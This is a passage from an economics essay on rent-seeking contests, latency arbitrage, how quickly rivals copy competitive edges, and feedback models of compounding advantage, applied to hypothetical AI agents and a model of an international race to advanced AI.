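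Suppose the patent is worth $10 million, one step costs $1 million and a double step costs $3 million. The table gives the results in millions of dollars when the leader is one step from the finish.

| Follower's steps to the finish | Leader expects | Follower expects | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level with the leader) | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

When the firms are tied, both take the expensive double step and waste much of the prize. A firm one step behind sometimes takes the double step to catch up and sometimes quits, and its expected profit is zero. A firm two steps behind always quits, and the leader finishes at the cheaper pace. A one-step lead is worth $5 million, half the value of the patent.

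As firms see each other's progress with less delay, the lead that makes a follower quit gets smaller, until any lead is enough. Secrecy stops rivals from copying a leader's method, but it also lets them gain on the leader unnoticed. If AI agents could monitor one another's progress almost instantly, a slight head start might be enough to discourage everyone else. The model assumes, however, that the firms are equally efficient and know each other's costs and prospects. A follower who thought the leader might be incompetent would have a reason to continue.

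A lead can also discourage rivals when the prize takes several wins. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) study such competitions, including a series of lawsuits or a fight over a technical standard, in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*. Suppose two equal rivals play the best of three raffles for a $100,000 prize. Luck decides the first raffle, and by their formulas the winner then expects to make about $67,200 from that point on, and the loser about $1,600. The loser, now unlikely to win the prize, spends only about $4,700 on the second raffle. The leader spends $14,100 and wins the prize seven times out of eight.

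Making a contest longer is not enough to make rivals spend the full value of the prize. Deng and colleagues show that in a tug-of-war, where a player must get a certain number of wins ahead, total spending stays below a fixed fraction of the prize, however large that number is. The same is true of any contest in which the order of past wins makes no difference. Spending can approach the full value of the prize if the winner has to win many rounds in a row, because one loss then wipes out the leader's progress, or if a tug-of-war sometimes resets to the start at random. Competition keeps consuming the prize only if the leader can still be overtaken and rivals believe this. The argument that competition limits compounding advantage is therefore stronger in fields that new technology keeps upsetting and weaker where early wins accumulate.

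### Laboratory spending and the lobbying puzzle

Since the 1980s, economists have run Tullock contests in which volunteers typically receive some money and can spend part of it on tickets for a prize. Volunteers commonly spend more than the theory predicts. With four players and a $16 prize, for example, the theory predicts that each will spend $3, or $12 in total. If each spent 50% more, the group would spend $18 on a $16 prize.

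Overconfidence is one possible explanation for overspending in contest experiments. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2024) models players who overestimate the effect of their own effort. With more than two players, this can raise total spending above the rational level and even above the value of the prize. It also attracts more players. But when there are only two, equally skilled players, overconfidence lowers spending by both, so it cannot explain overspending in every experiment.

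Overspending is not always a mistake. In *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, Baye, Kovenock and De Vries calculate how often perfectly rational players in an all-pay auction together spend more than the prize is worth. Their average total spending never exceeds the value of the prize, but the total does exceed it in 50% of contests with two players and in 44% when the number of players is very large.

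An agent that avoids overspending can still end up behind rivals who overspend. In the four-player example, if three players spend $4.50 each, the most profitable choice for the fourth is to spend about $1.20. It then expects to make 11 cents, but the three overspenders expect 40 cents each, because its low spending improves their odds. A player who cared about finishing ahead of the others would have to spend more than is profitable. This is one way competition for rank can destroy more wealth than competition for profit. Finding out whether AI agents overspend as people do would require experiments on the agents themselves.

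Interest groups generally seem to spend far less on lobbying than government favours are worth. Under contest theory, they should spend something close to the full value, and this puzzle is now named after Tullock. Suppose an industry spends $10 million on lobbying and gets a subsidy worth $1 billion. It has spent 1% of the prize, whereas two equal rivals in a raffle would together spend 50%.

Uneven contests could explain some of the gap between what firms spend on lobbying and what the prize is worth. In Siegel's lobbying example, a firm with a large enough head start wins a monopoly without anyone spending anything. In an all-pay auction between two firms, if one firm's costs are k times the other's, total spending is 1/k of the prize. Spending would fall to 1% of the prize only if one firm's costs were a hundred times the other's, which seems too extreme to be the usual explanation. Firms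 may also spend little because a subsidy benefits their whole industry, so each leaves the lobbying to others.

Money may also have little effect on political decisions. In a Tullock contest with two equal rivals and r = 0.02, each rival spends 0.5% of the prize, and doubling one's spending improves the odds by less than 2%. If so, the $10 million did not buy the subsidy, most of which would have gone to the same industry anyway. An acquisitive AI agent would then gain little by trying to buy influence, but if influence is cheap because few people compete for it, the agent could earn a very high return, and there would not yet be enough rivals to erode it.

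### The race to trade first

Stock exchanges provide some of the best data on a contest between automated competitors. When the price of an American share-index future jumps in Chicago, the prices that traders have posted for related shares and funds elsewhere are briefly out of date. The fastest trader can buy at an old price before the seller cancels the offer, which is called latency arbitrage. To be first, traders have spent heavily on microwave links between cities, undersea cables, computers next to the exchanges and skilled engineers. They measured the race in thousandths of a second around 2010 and in millionths and even billionths by 2021.

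Ordinary market data record only successful trades and cancellations, so nobody could see who had tried and failed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's record of every message about the 350 largest British shares over nine weeks in 2015, including messages that arrived too late. The record contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days, according to an NBER digest of the study, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Aquilina and colleagues identified races by looking for several firms trying to take or cancel the same offer at nearly the same time. They then estimated what winning was worth by comparing the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards.

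For the 100 largest companies, Aquilina and colleagues found 537 races per share per day, about one a minute, which accounted for 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later, but small random delays in the exchange's computers let it through first. The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money within a second. The races were worth about £1,000 a day in total for a typical share in this group, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate a total of about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

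The top three firms won about 55% of the races, and the top six won 82%. The top three also accounted for about 66% of the losses, so their large share of the wins came from entering many races rather than from an unusually high win rate. Smaller firms may enter only the races they expect to win. Individual races among the top firms therefore look close, but the cost of being fast enough to compete seems to keep most other firms out, leaving most of the prizes to a small group.

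The study also shows why copying does not remove this rent. When a second vending operator copies the first, prices fall and customers gain. But if a second trading firm becomes as fast as the first, the out-of-date offers remain and the exchange still processes messages one at a time, so one of the two firms gets the trade. Six equally fast firms would each expect a sixth of the prizes. Budish and two other economists had argued in 2015 that the prize survives even if everyone has identical technology, and that it drives a socially wasteful race for speed. Other investors pay for it, because anyone who posts a price has to allow for the risk of losing out to a faster trader. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that processing orders in frequent batches, which removes the reward for being slightly faster, would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

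Aquilina and colleagues measured the value of the prizes but not what the firms spent to win them, so their figures can't show how much of the $5 billion went to the cost of competing. A few firms win most of the prizes, which suggests that they may keep some of the money, because more firms would be winning if rivals had matched their speed cheaply.

### What the spending leaves behind

The contest models above treat everything a competitor spends as lost. This fits spending on a trip to the capital to visit a licensing official or a lunch with an airport manager. Other spending leaves something useful. A firm that loses a patent race still has its laboratory and what its researchers have learned, and an operator that loses the airport contract still has its demonstration machines. But in Krueger's account, owners who built factories in India only to qualify for licences lacked the materials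 to run them. A trading firm's microwave link is useful mainly while its rivals' links are slower.

Being able to reuse equipment does not by itself let competitors keep more of the prize. Suppose two equal operators in an all-pay auction for the airport can each recover half of what they spend by using the machines elsewhere. Each is then willing to spend up to $200,000, and on average they spend $200,000 between them. They recover $100,000 and lose the other $100,000, which equals the value of the prize, so their expected profit is still zero. But the contest has led them to build $100,000 worth of machines that they can use again.

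If only one competitor can reuse what it spends, it has a cost advantage. An operator that recovers 10 cents of every dollar can match its rival's limit of $100,000 at a net cost of $90,000, so it expects to keep $10,000 of the prize. An agent that already runs machines in twenty towns is more likely to find another use for a losing plan than one with machines in a single lobby. Its size alone lets it compete harder for the next contract, and learning or reinvestment could widen that advantage.

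## How quickly rivals copy an edge

Rivals who bid for the same contracts can compete away much of the profit, but the better operator still has its edge when the next contract comes up. Rivals have to copy the edge to remove it, so the argument that competition caps a compounding advantage depends on their copying it faster than it compounds.

A rival has to notice an excess return and work out its cause, then obtain the same means and use them on a large enough scale to push the return back down. Suppose a competing operator sees that the vending agent's machines are nearly empty every Friday while its own are half full. It can read the products and prices through the glass, but it will find it harder to work out why the agent stocks almonds in one lobby and crisps in another, because the reason is in sales records it can't see. It then needs a forecasting system and machines in the same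 lobbies. A long delay at any of these steps protects the agent, even if the others are quick.

### From hearing about a product to making it

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how fast news of their technology reached competitors. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

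Rivals get some of their know-how from each other's engineers. Von Hippel (1988) points out in *The Sources of Innovation* that an engineer who lacks a piece of know-how can develop it, which is slow and expensive, or ask someone who has it, who often works for a competitor. In at least one industry, engineers were almost uniformly willing to share what they knew with competitors' engineers.

Rivals take longer to copy a new product than to learn about it. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes a study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Legally copying a product cost about 65% of what the innovator had spent and took about 70% as long, counting everything from research to factory equipment and marketing. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the products, so the figures for those 14 are the innovating firms' own estimates.

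Together, the two sets of averages give a rough idea of an innovator's head start. Suppose a product takes three years to develop and therefore about 2.1 years to copy. Rivals who start as soon as they hear of the project would finish one to seven months after the innovator. Rivals who wait until they know how the product works, a year after its launch, would finish about three years behind. A firm with a 10-point edge for three years and none afterwards ends up about 1.35 times as rich as its rivals, close to the result for a persistence of 0.62.

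Among the successful patented products in Mansfield's sample, 60% had an imitator within four years. But for one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as the original development, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products. Patents do not reveal this know-how, and outsiders can't easily get it for some time.

Citations also suggest that firms take years to build on one another's work. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* estimates the typical lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

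Copying on a large scale was slower still. Mansfield found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing to start using an important new technique. The speed depended on how profitable the technique was and how much investment it needed, and the firms that expected to gain most tended to adopt first. This supports the argument for a cap, because a large edge gives rivals a stronger reason to copy it quickly. Late starters also replaced their old methods faster once they had begun.

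### What innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the value of innovation in US business between 1948 and 2001. An innovator collects around 7% of the gain at first, and this income then shrinks by about 20% a year.

Suppose a new process saves the economy $100 million every year from now on. The innovator receives $7 million in the first year and 20% less each year after that, or about $35 million in all. If a dollar next year is worth about 9% less than a dollar today, the innovator's income is worth about 2.2% of the savings.

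A fade of 20% a year is a persistence of 0.8, almost the same as the 0.79 that Mauboussin and Callahan report for US companies. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because Nordhaus describes the 20% as a judgement. Mansfield's figures also show innovators keeping more of the benefit. For 17 industrial innovations, the median return was 25% a year to the firm and 56% to society, so the firms kept far more than a fiftieth. Part of the difference is that Mansfield's 25% includes the normal return on the money invested, while Nordhaus counts only profit above it.

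Neither figure directly measures how far an innovator gets ahead of its rivals. Nordhaus compares innovators' gains with those of everyone who benefits, most of whom are customers. At his rate, an agent whose inventions were worth $1 trillion to the world would keep $22 billion, which could still make it much richer than any competitor.

### Trading strategies that anyone can read

Academic papers about the stock market offer an unusually clean test of how quickly rivals copy an edge. Once a researcher publishes a finding, for example that shares with some easily measured feature have outperformed others, any trader can learn about the edge and how to reproduce it, and needs only the money to trade on it.

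McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published strategies for predicting stock returns. Compared with the original studies, returns were 26% lower after the researchers' data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. Traders who had read the original study can't have caused the earlier fall. It mostly reflects luck, since researchers tend to publish strategies that happened to do well in their data. So if a strategy earned 10 points in the original study, about 7.4 were real and 4.2 were left after publication. Traders who read the study had apparently removed about 43% of the real edge.

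The excess return that survives copying may not be worth much. McLean and Pontiff found higher returns for strategies that rely on shares that are risky or hard to trade, where copying is expensive. Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, deducted trading costs and allowed for the fall in returns after publication, and found that the average strategy had an expected return of only about 0.04% a month.

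Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the Globe*, tested 241 strategies in 39 stock markets and found a reliable fall in returns after publication only in the United States. They suggest that obstacles to trading keep other markets partly separate. If so, even published strategies can go uncopied in markets where rivals face these obstacles.

Medallion's edge has lasted for decades, and its managers keep its methods secret. A single fund, famous because it succeeded, can't show how well secrecy usually works, but the contrast with the published strategies is large.

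### What blocks copying

Patenting an invention can mean giving up secrecy, because the application has to describe it. The firms Mansfield studied thought that patenting two of their unpatented products would have made those products cheaper and quicker to copy, because the patents would have disclosed what the firms had kept secret.

Patents were often a weak barrier to copying. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by 11% for the median patented product. The increase was about 30% for prescription drugs, which are otherwise easy to analyse and reproduce, but only about 7% in electronics and machinery. Firms thought patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half the patented innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%.

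Sometimes nobody understands the cause of an advantage, including the firm that has it. If the vending agent changes its suppliers, prices and delivery times in the same month and profits rise, neither the agent nor its rivals can tell which change was responsible. Rivals don't know what to copy, and the agent may fail to repeat its success in the next town. This kind of edge can last a long time, but its owner will have trouble expanding it.

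Other advantages, such as ten years of customers' good opinion, take time to build, and extra money shortens that time only so much. Some of the copies in Mansfield's study took longer to bring to market than the originals had. Customers may also be unable or unwilling to switch. Mansfield notes that firms sometimes could have copied a product but didn't, because they had no well-known brand. A building manager who has signed a five-year vending contract can't switch until it ends, even if a rival's machines are better.

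**Political connections.** Unlike the barriers so far, political connections can protect a firm whether or not it does anything well. In *Why Do Big Firms Stay on Top?*, Faccio and McConnell (2025) checked which of the 20 largest firms in each country in 2000 were still among the 20 largest in 2018. They counted a firm as connected if one of its top officers, directors or large shareholders was a government minister or a member of parliament. Overall, 43.8% of the firms were still in the top 20, but connected firms were more than twice as likely to be there as unconnected ones. The connected firms were no more profitable or productive and, if anything, performed worse.

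The effect appeared mainly in countries that restrict both foreign trade and foreign capital. Neither restriction alone was enough, presumably because a foreign rival could still export to the country or buy a business there.

Politically connected firms might differ from others in ways the data don't record, but evidence from Italy partly addresses this problem. About a quarter of Italy's largest firms had political connections in 1911. Laws and decrees of 1943 and 1944 cut ties to the fascist regime, and the firms that lost their connections became substantially more likely to fall from the top.

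Faccio and McConnell also found that 13.6% of the largest firms in 60 countries around 1910 were still among the largest in 2018. If large firms had been replaced at the 2000 to 2018 rate throughout, less than 1% would have lasted that long. Either large firms replaced one another more slowly earlier in the century, or a minority of them is very hard to dislodge.

Rivals who look at a politically connected firm's profits may see nothing worth copying. They could seek connections of their own, but a parliament has a limited number of members.

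### Whether copying has slowed down

Akcigit and Ates argue in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism* that knowledge now passes more slowly from leading American firms to those behind them. They offer this slowdown as an explanation for several trends of recent decades, including higher market concentration, fewer new firms and a wider productivity gap between the best firms and the rest.

In Akcigit and Ates's model, leaders and followers decide how much to innovate based on the gap between them. If followers learn less from leaders, the gap widens, and leaders can charge prices further above their costs. Followers and possible newcomers then see less chance of catching up and spend less on innovation, which protects the leaders further. Akcigit and Ates compared this slower diffusion of knowledge with other possible causes, including lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies and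 higher costs of entry. Slower diffusion did the most to reproduce the trends.

They did not observe the flow of knowledge directly. Their evidence is that the firms with the most patents have taken a growing share of new ones, and that patents have changed, especially since 2000, in a way that suggests leaders use them to keep knowledge from spreading. The firms Mansfield studied thought patents made little difference in most industries, so leaders would have to be using them differently now. Frank and Gao attribute the shortage of newly listed firms to listing rules and private funding. The model explains a wider set of facts than Frank and Gao's account, but a direct measurement of falling diffusion would be more convincing.

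### How far copies of AI models lag behind

For AI models, researchers can measure the lag between leader and follower in days. The leading developers mostly keep their models closed, meaning they run the models themselves and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The time an open-weight model takes to match an earlier closed one roughly measures how fast the leader's abilities spread.

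Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a combined index of benchmark scores to calculate how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on December 3, 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out.

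The research group Epoch AI finds, using its own index, that followers have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, so there is no sign here that followers are catching up.

The lag is longer for some abilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity in October 2026, was about level with the closed models of March and April. The British government's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, down from six to ten months for earlier models. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a test they have seen, so the public scores probably overstate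 how good the copies are. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

Whether three or four months is fast depends on what the leader can earn in that time. In 93 days, the vending agent's two-point edge would add about half a percent to its wealth relative to a rival. A trading agent that gained 1% a day would be two and a half times as rich as its rivals by then.

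Leaders also stay ahead after rivals copy them, because by then they have moved on. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in perpetual catch-up, since the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which measures the gap by the length of task a model can handle, estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months. Mozilla favours open software, but Epoch AI's estimate is similar. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. With a doubling time of three months, the same lag would mean tasks nearly 2.8 times as long. A follower can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the difference in ability grows.

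Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles faster, every 3.9 months. At that rate they would catch up in less than a year, though the lags Epoch AI has measured don't yet suggest that they will.

Most businesses can rent the closed model on the day of its release, so they don't have to wait for an open-weight copy. The lag therefore matters most for an edge held by the developer or by someone with early access. Raschka notes that developers may reach a given score privately before any public model does, which would give their own agents a longer head start than these figures show.

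### Which edges of an AI agent are easy to copy

If the vending agent runs on a model that anyone can rent, a rival can rent the same model within minutes. The rival gets the same skill at forecasting snack sales even if neither of them knows why the model is good at it.

The agent's prompt, the instructions its owner writes for it, is not much harder to copy. The rival may not see the text, but it can watch what the agent does, write something similar and adjust it until the results match. AI may also make it cheaper to work out how something was done. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users. It worked out which flaws they repaired and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Engineers at a competing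 firm would have charged much more for that work, though a rival's product is often harder to reconstruct than a repaired flaw.

Private data takes longer to copy. The agent collected its records of what sold in each lobby, at what price and in what weather, by running the machines, and a rival has to run machines for a similar time to collect its own. Developers have a similar advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) raises the possibility that closed labs will pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which the makers of downloadable models mostly don't receive.

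Accounts are also slow to copy. The agent may have a credit line, a long record of good reviews and a supplier who ships before being paid, while a new operator with an identical model has none of these. Some of these advantages belong to the owner rather than the agent, so the owner would keep them after switching to another model.

Computing power costs money, and the supply is limited. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A rival that downloads a model can run it only on hardware it has or can rent, so with a tenth of the hardware it can run about a tenth as many copies. This matters a great deal in research or trading, where an agent can use as much computing power as it gets, but hardly at all in vending, where one copy can manage many machines.

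Permissions, meaning what the agent's owner and other people allow it to do, can also give an agent an edge. An agent that may sign contracts and spend up to $50,000 without asking can take a good site while a rival agent waits for somebody to approve the lease. The rival's owner could grant the same authority in an afternoon, but may not want to. Permission from a regulator or a stock exchange can take months. The owner can also withdraw the agent's authority at any time, whereas no competitor can revoke an edge in forecasting.

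## When a lead grows faster than rivals can catch up

An agent can spend its profits on whatever takes rivals longest to copy, such as private data or hardware. Its lead in wealth then increases its edge, which in turn widens the lead, and the cap worked out earlier no longer applies.

### A two-line model

Let L be the agent's lead, the logarithm of its wealth relative to its rival's. L is 0 when they are equally rich and 1 when the agent is about 2.7 times as rich. Let e be the agent's edge, the excess return it earns each year. Then

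yearly change in L = e − kL

yearly change in e = gL − fe

The edge makes the lead grow, while drains such as spending, tax and gifts shrink the lead at rate k. Copying erodes the edge at rate f, and the lead rebuilds it at rate g. If g is 0.024, being 2.7 times as rich as its rival adds 2.4 percentage points a year to an agent's edge, before copying erodes any of the gain.

Suppose the lead changes slowly enough for the edge to settle where the gain balances the fade. Then gL = fe, so the edge equals (g / f) × L. The lead grows if this is more than the drain, kL, and shrinks if it is less. A lead therefore dies away only if

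f × k > g

With the earlier fade rate of 0.48 and a drain of 0.05, the threshold for g is 0.48 × 0.05, or 0.024. At that drain, an agent 2.7 times as rich as its rival loses five percentage points a year more than the rival does, which is about the yearly shortfall that Arnott and colleagues found for American family fortunes. The table gives the rate at which L eventually grows or shrinks.

| Feedback g | No drain | Drain of 0.05 |
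|---|---|---|
| 0 | levels off | −5.0% a year |
| 0.012 | +2.4% a year | −2.4% a year |
| 0.024 | +4.6% a year | levels off |
| 0.048 | +8.5% a year | +4.2% a year |
| 0.24 | +31% a year | +27% a year |

Without a drain, any feedback makes the gap widen, but the effect of weak feedback takes a long time to show. An agent that starts with a 10-point edge and a g of 0.024 is 1.3 times as rich as its rival after ten years, only slightly more than the 1.23 times it would reach with no feedback. Its edge has fallen to about 1.3 points, which would look like ordinary competitive erosion to someone who saw only that decade. But the edge then starts to climb, and by the fiftieth year it is nearly 8 points and the agent is 5.6 times as rich as its rival.

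Faster copying slows this process but doesn't stop it. If the edge halved every three months, L would still grow by about 0.9% a year with no drain. The size of the starting edge also doesn't determine whether the lead grows, only how far ahead the agent is at any date.

With feedback, speeding up the agent and its rivals equally can turn a shrinking lead into a growing one, whereas without feedback the effects cancelled out. Suppose g is 0.012, half the threshold, and the agent and its rivals all start to work ten times as fast. The fade rate rises tenfold, to 4.8. But g rises a hundredfold, to 1.2, because the agent adds to its edge ten times as often and each addition earns ten times as much per year. If tax and spending continue at the same annual rate, the threshold rises only to 4.8 × 0.05, or 0.24, so the lead grows. It would keep shrinking only if tax and spending sped up too.

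For ordinary companies g is probably small. Frank and Gao's figures on cheap credit for large firms suggest that it is above zero, but Mundt and colleagues found that size made little or no difference to returns among companies that lasted for decades. The model also cannot predict where a growing lead ends. Over a century, the agent in the example above would become 20 million times as rich as its rival, but conditions would surely change before then.

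### Why leaders often invest more

Economists studied this loop long before anyone applied it to AI, at first mostly in industries where costs fall with experience. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, Cabral and Riordan (1994) model two firms that sell similar products to one buyer after another, and each sale lowers the seller's later costs. They define increasing dominance as the leader being more likely than the laggard to win the next sale, and increasing increasing dominance as the leader's chance also rising with the length of its lead.

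Both patterns appear if the firms care very little about future profits, or care about them nearly as much as about present ones. In between, neither is certain. Cabral and Riordan construct examples in which a firm learns everything it can in two sales and being ahead gives no such advantage.

When a longer lead does keep improving the leader's chances, the ability to learn leaves the firms worse off, although society is better off. The likely reason is that both firms cut prices to win early sales that will be valuable later, so customers gain more than the total benefit of learning. This is rent dissipation again, except that customers receive what the firms give up. If a firm can also save some fixed costs by leaving the market, the leader may have a reason to price low enough to drive the laggard out.

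Learning curves flatten, which limits how long they can sustain a lead. Suppose costs fall by 20% each time a firm doubles its total experience. An operator that has run 40 vending sites then has costs 20% below those of one that has run 20. After each runs another thousand sites, the difference shrinks to about 0.6%. The leader keeps its 20% advantage only if it wins twice as many new sites as its rival.

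A leader also has a more general reason to invest more than its rivals. Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, start from the fact that profit is sales multiplied by the markup on each sale. Suppose the vending agent sells 1,000 snacks a day at a markup of 40 cents, and its rival sells 500 at 20 cents. An improvement that adds 50 sales a day and 2 cents to the markup is worth $41 a day to the agent and $21 to the rival. If it costs $30 a day, only the agent will buy it.

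The agent's purchase then discourages the rival further. If the rival loses 50 sales and 2 cents per snack as a result, the same improvement is worth only $19 a day to the rival, because it would apply to fewer sales. Athey and Schmutzler show that in a wide range of standard models of competition, leaders invest more, provided that improving isn't much more expensive for a firm that is already good.

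That proviso does not hold for radical innovations. Suppose a new kind of machine cuts anyone's cost to 50 cents a snack. The agent, whose cost is 60 cents, saves $100 a day. The rival, whose cost is 80 cents, saves $150 a day even though it sells half as many. The rival has more to gain because the new machine makes the agent's past improvements worthless.

The result is most certain when firms look only at immediate profits or fix their investment plans well in advance. If three or more patient firms keep revising their plans, each may invest partly to influence what the others do later, and this can outweigh the leader's advantage. AI agents that reconsider their plans every day might well fall into this less predictable case.

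Athey and Schmutzler note that market shares can converge even when the leader invests more in every period, if past improvements lose their value quickly enough. A leader's share is more likely to grow when its investment takes customers from rivals, as advertising tends to, than when it brings new customers into the market, some of whom will buy from the rivals.

In practice, leaders tended to extend their leads in video recorders and computer operating systems, where each user makes the product more useful to others, and Walmart cut its costs repeatedly as its share grew. But in semiconductors, mainframe computers and aircraft, lagging firms sometimes made very large investments and took the lead.

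When the returns to research are uncertain, a laggard can also overtake the leader by luck, and it then has the stronger incentive to invest. The leader can reduce this danger by working on the same ideas as the laggard, so that both succeed or fail together. In a theory by Cabral that Athey and Schmutzler cite, the laggard prefers a different line of research because that is its only way to get ahead, but the leader still tends to pull away.

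*Perpetual Leapfrogging in Bertrand Duopoly* (Giovannetti, 2001) studies two firms that compete on price and can adopt a cheaper technology in every period. When products are identical, the firm with lower costs takes the whole market but earns only the difference in costs. If both adopt the same technology, neither recovers what it paid, so a firm has little reason to adopt when it expects its rival to do so. In such a market, the lead can switch between the firms repeatedly.

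### A model of a race to advanced AI

The economist Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same kind of reasoning to two competing economies, which could be countries or blocs of countries. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any work a human can) fades and when it reinforces itself. The economies are far larger than one agent in a market, but the mechanism is the same.

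Sytsma tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses that AI and in the hardware available to run it. In some versions of the model, the follower can also lag in its stock of other capital. Each gap is measured as a logarithm, like L above, and together they determine the gap in income. A temporary head start of 3 to 24 months opens these gaps, and the feedbacks then determine how they change.

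If hardware is plentiful and no gap feeds itself directly, two equations decide what happens next:

yearly change in technology gap = β × deployment gap − (technology fade rate × technology gap)

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − (deployment fade rate × deployment gap)

Here β measures how much a country learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how much improving its AI widens that use. The gaps close only if the product of the two fade rates exceeds β × ρ. This is the earlier condition, f × k > g, in different notation, where f × k is the product of the two fade rates and g is the strength of the loop between them.

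Sytsma finds two ways for the gaps to diverge even if AI cannot improve itself. The first is this loop between use and learning, which the report calls a flywheel. In one worked example, all the gaps fade at 20% a year and the AI is only as productive as a person. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so the loop has a strength of 0.81, well above the fading product of 0.04. Over twenty years, income diverges about as much as in an example with self-improving AI.

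The other way needs scarce hardware. A shortage of chips or electricity limits how widely the leader can use its AI, which might seem to help the follower. But a richer country can afford to build more data centres, run more AI in them and learn more from it. If μ measures how strongly income turns into hardware, the gaps diverge when

β × μ > technology fade rate × (hardware fade rate − μ)

With both fade rates at 0.15 and μ at 0.05, the leader pulls away once β exceeds 0.3. Scarce hardware can also keep a lead steady. In Sytsma's example of a lasting but bounded lead, β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4, so the loop between use and learning would make the lead grow without limit if chips were plentiful. The lead stays bounded only because hardware runs short and μ is too small to relieve the shortage.

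The third possibility is self-improving AI. If better AI speeds up AI research, the technology gap can widen by itself, and the fade rate in the first equation becomes negative. Slow investment in other capital delays all three kinds of divergence but doesn't prevent them.

### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 21% of the runs, the gaps closed over time. In about half, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower within twenty years, which requires its income to grow about 26 percentage points faster per year. In the remaining runs, which also count as divergent, the leader's income was on average only about 30% larger after twenty years.

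Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included self-improving AI. Of the other 82, 80 included the loop through hardware and two had only the flywheel. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often gaps closed, as one would expect if the feedbacks determine whether a gap widens or closes.

These shares depend on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the technology feedback evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, where a negative value means that the gap fades by itself and a positive one that it widens. In this model, every positive value makes the gaps diverge, whatever the other values are, so the choice of range alone made 62.5% of the runs diverge.

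About 78% of the roughly 2,500 runs with self-improving AI reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs without it. In more than half of the runs without self-improving AI, the gaps eventually closed. Two people who disagree about whether AI will improve itself could therefore both accept the simulations and make opposite forecasts.

The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Both run evenly from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence to narrow them, so their product averages 0.25, while the product of the two fade rates never exceeds 0.11. If hardware never ran short, about six in seven of the runs without self-improvement would also diverge. The flywheel rarely produced an extreme gap on its own because hardware usually ran short first, so the rarity of these gaps is not evidence that the loop between use and learning is weak.

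The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves by a factor of about four a year, a natural logarithm of 1.4. Automating AI research might make this progress four times as fast, adding 3 × 1.4. Sytsma assumes that half of the extra progress matters for the quality of AI in general, and that the leader keeps a quarter of that half after rivals have copied the rest. The result is 0.53, which is rounded down to 0.50.

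The last of these assumptions nearly settles the question the model is used to study, because the share of an advance that stays with the leader depends on how fast rivals copy it. If only a twentieth stayed, the limit would be about 0.1. The calculation gives the amount by which the gap widens each year while only the leader has automated its research, but the model also treats this amount as a permanent percentage growth rate for the gap. The amount and the rate match when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's, but otherwise a temporary head start would describe the situation better.

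Sytsma acknowledges that the model's straight-line relationships may not last. If followers caught up faster the further behind they were, most cases of endless divergence would become very large but finite gaps. Mansfield's finding that firms adopt more profitable techniques sooner is some reason to expect this. The model also leaves out alliances, and it assumes that the leader's AI does what its operators intend.

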